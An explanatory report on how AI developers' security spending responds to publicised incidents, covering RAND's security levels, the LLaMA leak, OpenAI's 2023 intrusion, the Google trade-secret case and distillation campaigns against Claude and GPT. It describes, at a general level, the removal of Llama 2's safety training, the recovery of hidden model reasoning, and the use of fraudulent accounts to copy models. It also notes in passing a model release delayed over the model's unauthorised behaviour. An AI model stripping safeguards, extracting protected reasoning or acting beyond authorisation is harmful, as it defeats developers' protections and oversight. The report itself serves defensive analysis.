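# How AI developers' investment in security responds to publicised incidents

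## What security investment covers and how a response can be recognised

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Criminals, rival firms and foreign governments have reasons to steal what these companies build, and some customers want to use it to do harm. Security investment means the money, staff time and computing power used to protect against either group, as well as the delays that this protection often causes to other work.

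Since 2023, several AI developers have had security failures that became public through the company's own announcement, the press, a court or a regulator. Whether they invest more in security afterwards matters beyond their shareholders, because a stolen or misused model can hurt people who had no say in how well the company protected it. Finding out whether they do requires knowing what the companies have to protect, how well they protect it now, and what an outsider could see if they improved.

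### Model weights

A trained AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explained that a thief would want the weights more than anything else a developer holds because they contain the result of all the data, research and computing power that went into training. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

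A thief pays none of that and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and thought that a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

Once a file has been copied, nobody can reliably get every copy back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes this problem for models whose developers publish the weights on purpose. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep it or post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make them install a later fix.

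Theft of a model's weights is worse, because the thief can also remove the safeguards. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how his group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

### Theft, intrusion and misuse

A developer needs different defences against theft of its model weights, unauthorised access to its internal systems and misuse by customers.

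The large size of model weight files makes them harder to steal. RAND estimated that frontier models took up terabytes of storage in 2024 and expected them to grow. A company can slow theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Copying out a two-terabyte file at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic limits outgoing data, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay that draws on the company's risk report from February of that year.

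Internal systems also hold valuable source code, documents, staff messages and research plans. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the techniques behind the models, which exist partly in code and partly in people's heads. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect these, because a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal an idea. In September 2026, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached private code at OpenAI during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Their access was unauthorised, but reaching code is different from copying weights.

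One defence against intruders is allowlisting, which means that a company's computers run only programs it has approved. An intruder who gets onto a machine therefore cannot run their own tools. Allowlisting does not stop someone from logging in with an employee's password and reading messages.

A customer can misuse a model without breaking in, by asking it for help with something harmful, such as an attack on a computer network. Developers train their models to refuse, screen requests with classifiers (programs that sort harmful from harmless text), watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. They can also vet people before giving them access. OpenAI, for example, offers vetted defenders GPT-5.5 Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that is more permissive on security tasks. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is also done through customer accounts. OKdiario's *OpenAI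 dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week to stop it.

The distinction affects what counts as a response. Closing fraudsters' accounts after a misuse scandal and locking down data centres to protect model weights address separate problems, and neither helps with the other. Even for weight theft alone, RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, from software flaws to bribery and armed break-in, and concluded that strong protection against one category leaves a company open to the others.

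### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5 roughly measures how well a developer protects its weights, with each level indicating which attackers the defences are likely to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each of the 38 attack methods was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They then assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it protects against.

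| Level | Attackers the level is meant to stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An individual trying their luck |
| SL2 | Opportunistic criminals | Ransomware, phishing emails sent in bulk |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Lapsus$, a group that stole source code and staff passwords from the chip maker Nvidia in 2022 |
| SL4 | The leading state hacking organisations, in most of their standard operations | A capable state for which the company is a low priority |
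| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in most of their top-priority operations | A leading state that badly wants this company's weights |

The examples for SL2 to SL5 follow Ladish's talk. Even SL5 does not guarantee protection, because RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. Engineers are still working out what SL5 requires in practice, and the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026.

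Estimates of developers' security levels have risen slightly. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart, in an undated talk titled *Security*, put most at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places developers broadly at SL3 in 2026, with some SL4 measures, such as Anthropic's allowlisting. The company's cap on outgoing data only partly meets SL4, because it is enforced in the network and SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

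Bengio and colleagues add that some developers have committed to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security.

All of these figures are informed guesses. Thiergart said that no developer's level is public, and the rise since 2024 is small enough that it could come from different people making the guesses. An independent audit would establish a developer's level, but the methods for one are not ready. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues had more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society rank what the field most needs, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits, though the need for them is hard to dispute.

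AI developers still have a lot of security work to do. Ladish's rough guess was that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, an expense that a company would struggle to hide. Most responses to incidents are far smaller and much harder to see.

### Confirmed cases of weight theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral. The two findings are consistent if both cases count as leaks, which Bengio and colleagues mention separately from theft.

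The finding is less certain to hold in late 2026. Outsiders got into internal systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic that year, and OpenAI also had a suspected spy on its staff. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American news site Vox from November 2026, OpenAI said it had no indication so far that the employee had improperly obtained weights. The intruders at Anthropic reached Slack, the staff messaging system. Neither account confirms a theft, though OpenAI's wording leaves open the possibility that one will be discovered later.

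The public record of attacks would be a poor guide even if it were up to date. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. A foreign government may therefore already have some developer's weights.

For the same reason, there is no example of how a frontier developer behaves after a confirmed, public theft of its most valuable asset. The existing evidence comes from leaks, misuse, and intrusions that reached code or messages, so it cannot show whether a real theft would provoke a much stronger reaction.

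### What stands in for a security budget

Developers publish little about what they spend on security. When reporters put former employees' complaints to OpenAI in autumn 2026, a spokesperson said the company "invests heavily" in its security programme, a phrase that gives no amount, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

Some of the silence is reasonable, and RAND accepts that companies have information about threats and defences that they cannot responsibly share. Security work is also hard to account for separately because it overlaps with ordinary engineering. Rebuilding the staff login system, for example, is both maintenance and security work. Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing is now public (Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from it in *AI #193*), and outsiders may eventually learn more from filings of this kind.

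Until then, the amount has to be inferred from things that people outside the company can observe.

Staffing is the closest proxy for spending, since engineers are expensive and scarce. The Indian Express reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure. The figure is unusually specific, but it comes from one unnamed person, and nobody can convert it into a cost without knowing how many production engineers the company has. Reassigned engineers can also return to their old work in a few months without any announcement.

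New controls are easier to confirm when the company describes them in a published document, but the description seldom shows how much of the company a control covers or what it cost. A control can be cheap, such as closing a batch of accounts in an afternoon, whereas enforcing a data cap in hardware means changing equipment across a data centre.

Computing power counts as security investment because the chips that run a classifier on every customer request could otherwise be used to train the next model. If a developer disclosed what share of its chips went to such work, outsiders could roughly estimate how much it spends on it.

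Pausing or delaying work may be the most expensive substitute, and it is hard to conceal when customers are waiting for the product. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). However, the reasons for a delay need checking. OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, so at most part of that cost counts as protection from thieves and abusive customers. A company may also give safety as the reason for a delay that it needed anyway.

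### Four questions to ask of each case

A developer may announce better security after an incident becomes public. To determine whether this is a response to the incident, we need to know what changed and by how much, how soon it changed, what else could have caused the change, and whether it lasted.

Readers can judge the size of a change only if they know the starting point, and a statement such as "We have strengthened our defences" does not give one. A promise to hire is weaker evidence of a response than a hire, and a control that the company installed before the incident is not evidence of a response at all, even if the announcement features it prominently.

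Identifying a response to publicity requires knowing both when the developer learned of the incident and when the public did, because the developer often learns well before the public. If it acts between those dates, it is responding to the incident and not directly to publicity, though it may have expected the story to come out. A company can move staff or stop a project within days, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect that securing facilities and the hardware supply chain would take years. A fast response is therefore likely to consist of the measures that are quickest to reverse, and a slow one is hard to trace to any single event.

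The greatest difficulty in recognising a response is ruling out other causes. A developer may tighten security because its new model is more dangerous than the last one, and several have promised to do so at set capability thresholds. It may also have more revenue to spend, or a new law may require the change. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by February 2024, and Ladish, who had been one of the two, did not connect the growth with any incident. If a break-in had made headlines in the middle of that period, the hiring would have looked like a reaction to it. Comparing the developer with its rivals helps somewhat, because a shared cause is more likely if developers that had no incident made the same change in the same months. But that shared cause may be the incident itself, since one company's incident may also alarm its rivals.

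It takes time to find out whether a change lasted, because staff drift back to product work, paused projects resume, and emergency rules gain exceptions. Enough time has passed to check the responses to incidents in 2023 and 2024, but not OpenAI's reassignment of engineers in August 2026.

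## Early leaks and intrusions at Meta, OpenAI and Google, 2023 to 2024

In 2022 and 2023, weights for Meta's LLaMA models spread online, an outsider read OpenAI's internal discussions, and an engineer copied AI-related design documents from Google's network. The public learned of the Meta leak within days, of the Google theft when prosecutors charged the engineer in March 2024, and of the OpenAI intrusion only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. Enough time has passed to compare what each company did before and after the public found out.

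### Meta's LLaMA leak

Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights. Meta decided each application case by case and licensed the models for noncommercial research, which it said was partly to prevent misuse.

Within weeks, somebody had posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

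The approval scheme was weak because once Meta had sent out copies of the weights, their security depended on every recipient. A cap on outgoing data could not protect weights that Meta had chosen to share. Meta could have approved fewer people, marked each copy to trace leaks, or kept the weights and let researchers query the model. It promised none of these in its reply to Vice. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said the release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness".

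Meta tried to stop the spread by sending GitHub, a code-sharing site, a copyright complaint about one user's copy, which then went offline. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, cautioned users against uploading the weights. Takedown requests cost little, but they could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

In July 2023 Meta openly released the next generation, Llama 2. The leak may have influenced that choice, because once the weights were circulating, the approval rules mainly restrained people who obeyed them. For example, *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that a Stanford team was withholding the weights of Alpaca, a model it had built on LLaMA, while it talked to Meta, whereas bad actors could use the leaked copy. In *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, published in Fortune the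 week of the leak, Guzman (2023) reported that it had also set off a public argument about whether companies should share their models at all.

However, Meta already favoured sharing its models before the leak. It told Vice that it had given researchers earlier language models in the same way. Its takedown requests suggest that in March it still wanted to control who had the weights. By 2024 the reported reasons for its openness were that current models posed little danger and that outside engineers could find and fix problems. Neither reason depends on the leak. The leak probably made it easier for Meta to act on an existing preference, but Meta has not published the internal discussions that would show whether it did.

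Meta announced no new protection for its weights, and releasing them openly removed most of the reason to guard them from thieves. Meta was still sharing its models freely in mid-2024.

### OpenAI's undisclosed intrusion

In early 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times article that revealed the intrusion.

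Executives told staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the executives made this decision because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

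Both reasons concern the harm this particular intruder was likely to do. Neither addresses the possibility that worried some staff, that a more capable attacker could have got in the same way. The most sophisticated state attacks seldom become public, as RAND's experts had said, so the lack of a known tie to a government was weak reassurance.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI systems, warned in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members later in 2023, after the intrusion, according to a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026. Reuters also reported that the intruder had taken details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

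OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. This makes the break-in less serious, but if both accounts are right, any employee, or anyone with an employee's login, could read details about GPT-4 in those channels.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company had fired him for leaking other information and argued that the decision was politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. The dispute matters because, while the intrusion was secret, only people inside the company who knew about it could press for better security.

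### OpenAI's measures before and after publication

OpenAI made several security announcements in 2024, and most of the prominent ones came before the Times article of 4 July.

On 3 May 2024, OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, which called for six measures to add to existing security controls. The Decoder reported that the post focused on protecting model weights and that OpenAI said AI models were already targets for attackers. The measures were proposals, so the post is evidence of what OpenAI thought the field needed, not of spending.

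Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, an undated summary of OpenAI's own description, provides better evidence of controls in use. OpenAI required several people to approve access to unreleased weights and restricted the traffic that could leave the network. These protections are substantial, but OpenAI did not say when it installed them, so some may have followed the 2023 intrusion and others may have already been in place. Matt Knight, the head of security at the time, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

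On 28 May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. OpenAI also said it would consult outside specialists such as Rob Joyce, a former US cybersecurity official. On 13 June, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, joined the board and the committee. OpenAI stressed his cybersecurity experience (OpenAI, 2024).

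None of this can be a direct response to the July article. OpenAI might have expected the story, since Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before the article appeared, but there are other explanations for the timing. When OpenAI announced the committee, it said it had begun training its next frontier model. Morris (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that Altman had dismantled the company's AI safety team only weeks earlier. A new committee would have helped to answer that criticism even if nobody had broken into the messaging system.

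The intrusion might still have prompted the measures more than a year later. Anthropic's behaviour is slight evidence against this. The Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both already locking down their technical operations by July 2024, although the intruder had not broken into Anthropic. More capable models gave both companies a reason to tighten security.

OpenAI took a further step after publication when it adopted the committee's recommendations on 16 September, as set out in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The company said it was adding staff to its round-the-clock security teams and expanding "internal information segmentation", which limits employees to the information meant for them. The committee became an independent board body with the power to delay a model's release, and Altman was not among its listed members. In October Dane Stuckey joined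 as chief information security officer.

Segmentation is the measure that best fits the 2023 intrusion, because it limits what someone can read with one stolen login. If OpenAI had announced it in summer 2023, it would have looked like a direct response to the intrusion. By September 2024 the connection was much weaker. The committee had started its 90-day review five weeks before the Times article, so the review was already due to end in late August when the article appeared. The article may have influenced the committee's recommendations or how quickly OpenAI hired Stuckey, but there is no public evidence of either.

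OpenAI reacted much more visibly to a separate flaw that became public in the same week. On 2 July an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, showed that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations without encryption. By 5 July OpenAI had patched the app to encrypt them, as Fortune (2024) reported. The public knew exactly what was wrong, the flaw affected customers, and the repair was small. The intrusion had no such simple fix and was more than a year old when it became public.

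It is hard to say how well the 2024 changes lasted. OpenAI later wrote on its website that it was expanding its security programme and recruiting engineers. But carrying out a commitment to segmentation across a company can take years, and in 2026 former employees still described wide internal access to sensitive work as a long-standing problem.

### Google's monitoring and the trade-secret case

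Google's case is documented in much more detail because prosecutors had to explain in court how the theft happened. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software for the data centres where it trains its models. He was authorised to see confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and he took design documents, not model weights.

Google already had extensive monitoring. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the company logged certain transfers out of its network, compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges, and limited network access for staff travelling to China.

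Ding got past the first of these controls by copying material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information that would have identified the material as Google's (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*). The uploads went on from May 2022 to May 2023. Prosecutors put the total at over 14,000 files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), and the trial focused on 105 documents that they called trade secrets. While Ding was in China working on his own start-up, a former intern scanned Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if he was there.

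Google detected a later upload, on 2 December 2023, when Ding sent more files to another personal account. An investigator questioned him within six days. He said that he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The indictment does not indicate that Google searched his older activity at that stage. On 29 December Google learned, though not through its own monitoring, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found the year of uploads.

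The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. The three-week delay in December also gave Ding time to download the trade secrets to his personal computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he did this less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which was after he had signed the statement. A search of his history on 8 December might have prevented the download.

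Google's access controls were another weak point, though prosecutors and the defense disagreed about how weak they were. Prosecutors said in the indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees who needed them for their jobs. Ding's lawyers replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google's system of confidentiality labels was incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

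They had a legal reason to say so, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. Poor security at Google would therefore have helped the defence. The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage ones, because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Google's protections thus met the legal standard, even though its monitoring had missed a year of uploads.

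NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported.

Google announced no new security measure in its reported comments on the case. After the arrest, it described Ding as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). After the verdict, a vice president thanked the jury for sending a message that theft has serious consequences (Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026)). Google may well have improved its monitoring without announcing it. It had little reason to publicise major changes while its lawyers and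 the government needed a jury to accept that the old protections were reasonable.

### How the responses compare

The Google actions that outsiders can date came before the theft was publicised. The company locked Ding out after learning of his start-up, more than two months before his indictment, and then found the theft by searching his network history. OpenAI also knew of its intrusion before the public did, and its most visible security measures of 2024 preceded the Times article. Meta learned of its leak at roughly the same time as the public and announced no stronger protection.

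Each kind of publicity also put pressure on a different target. The LLaMA leak led to an argument about whether models should be open, which Meta could answer by changing its release policy without improving its security. The Times article raised the question of whether OpenAI was secure enough, but by then the company could point to a new committee and a former head of the National Security Agency. The prosecution revealed the most about a company's defences but put the least pressure on the company, because Google appeared as the victim, the government paid for the case, and the punishment fell on Ding.

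The low stakes at the time may also explain the muted responses. In June 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society. If executives at other developers agreed, they had little reason to accept large costs and delays after losing forum messages or design documents. They might spend far more to protect a model they considered dangerous.

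## Copying models through their outputs, 2025 and 2026

A developer may also spend more on security when a failure strengthens a competitor. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had built R1 by copying one of OpenAI's models through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. American developers have since reported distillation on a far larger scale.

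### How distillation works

A company that wants to copy a model first opens ordinary customer accounts with the developer. It sends the model many prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as writing software, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on the prompts and answers until that model responds in much the same way. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student.

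Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this on a small scale in a 2024 study. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate and process them into 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to help train a version of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the study in a review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

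Larger campaigns collect other outputs as well as answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek also had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers, and a student model can learn from the grades. Copiers particularly want the teacher's chain of thought, the steps it writes before it answers. These steps include abandoned approaches and corrections, so they are better training material than the answer alone. Partly for this reason, OpenAI shows only summaries of the reasoning to customers who connect their own software to its models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

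Copying a model through its outputs does not require a break-in. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so limiting how many employees can reach them does not prevent it. Capping outgoing data does not help either, because the developer sells the model's answers, which have to leave the network. The copier gets less than someone who stole the weights would, since the student model picks up some of the teacher's abilities but is not a duplicate. Anthropic warns that the student is also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

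Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and distillation is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about competitors who distil another developer's models systematically and without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build rival products.

### OpenAI's tightening in 2025

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal security. Employees could see only the projects they had clearance for, and internal systems stayed offline unless someone had approved an internet connection. Data centres had stricter entry rules, and OpenAI had introduced biometric checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relayed the report, presented the changes as a response to the DeepSeek affair. OpenAI said they were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident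 had caused them.

The dates partly support OpenAI. The Decoder's example of the clearance rule is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, four months before R1. The article also lists the recruitment of Paul Nakasone and Dane Stuckey, who both joined in 2024, and OpenAI promised that September to limit employees to the information meant for them. None of these steps can be a reaction to DeepSeek's success. The offline rule and the stricter entry to data centres may have come later, and the allegations may have sped them up, but OpenAI has not published the dates.

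Most of the measures also protect against threats other than distillation. Keeping systems offline makes it harder for an intruder to send weights out, clearance limits what a disloyal employee can learn, and entry rules keep strangers away from the machines. None of these measures affects a customer who sends prompts from another country. To hinder the copying it alleged, OpenAI would have needed to vet its customers more closely, look for suspicious patterns in their requests, or reveal less of its models' reasoning.

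DeepSeek could still have influenced the decision, because executives who believe a rival has copied their model's answers may expect that rival to try bribery or hacking next. But The Decoder reports that OpenAI was also responding to US officials' warnings about industrial espionage, particularly by China. Those warnings fit the measures better than the DeepSeek allegations do, because clearances and locked doors are meant to stop spies.

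### The campaigns reported in 2026

In early 2026 developers began to publish details. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, and had got round OpenAI's access restrictions by using third-party services that hid the source of their requests.

On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company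 through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much higher. The company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and gave these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
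| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the defences Anthropic announced in February did not end the copying. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group.

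Anthropic had also known about Alibaba since at least 10 June. In a letter to two US senators that day, it accused people linked to the company of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, more than 120 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, but the later count may include older exchanges that the first one missed.

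In April a White House memo also accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They considered distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

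The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat every item on the list as established.

### Replies and independent evidence

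The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's original allegations when The Decoder covered them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer questions about the advisory, according to National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. But Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

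The day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. That is a reply to the objection to distillation in general, but not to the complaint about fake accounts. Chinese representatives had told American officials in July talks that they were willing to act where theft was proven, Mediafax reports.

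Outside researchers have found some evidence of copying but no proof. In August 2026 a group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations gave several openly available models the first few words of hidden reasoning from American models. For certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express.

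Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies that say they are victims. Only they can see the accounts and requests, but they also benefit if the government restricts their Chinese competitors. Anthropic argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as strong backers of the government's investigation.

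### The defences developers added

Unlike OpenAI's measures of 2025, most of those that developers described in 2026 do address copying by customers:

- Anthropic built classifiers that look for the patterns typical of distillation, such as the same kind of prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, and tools that spot accounts acting together.
- It made identity checks stricter for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often used these routes.
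- OpenAI closed off ways of recovering hidden reasoning and began to hold back answers that might expose it.
- OpenAI also took action against more accounts each week over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.
- Both companies share technical signs of distillation with other developers.

The September advisory also recommended altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make those answers less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) explains that a developer can also send these accounts to a weaker model without telling them. Either measure would harm an honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspected. In February Anthropic said it was still developing safeguards that would make its answers less useful to copiers without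 making them worse for everyone else.

Restricting who can use a model may be the most reliable defence. Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public. A developer that does this gives up most of the sales it could have made.

Developers fixed particular flaws quickly, sometimes before the public heard about them. In early July 2026, the researchers who studied Kimi K3 also recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The same attacks no longer worked after they told the companies about them. The researchers' paper is dated 10 August.

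In August, the security firm Xint found another flaw that let users recover reasoning OpenAI meant to hide. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, three days before Xint published its findings, and paid the firm $6,000. Publicity cannot have prompted the fix, which came first, but OpenAI may have acted sooner because it knew Xint was about to publish.

OpenAI also stopped a campaign that it linked to people associated with Moonshot. According to Tom's Hardware, attempts to extract reasoning began at a low volume on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had ended the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI had logged 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. The public learned of the campaign only at the end of September.

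OpenAI introduced broader protection in November with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It trained them to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, added classifiers to check inputs and outputs, and limited the reuse of reasoning between conversations and organisations, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

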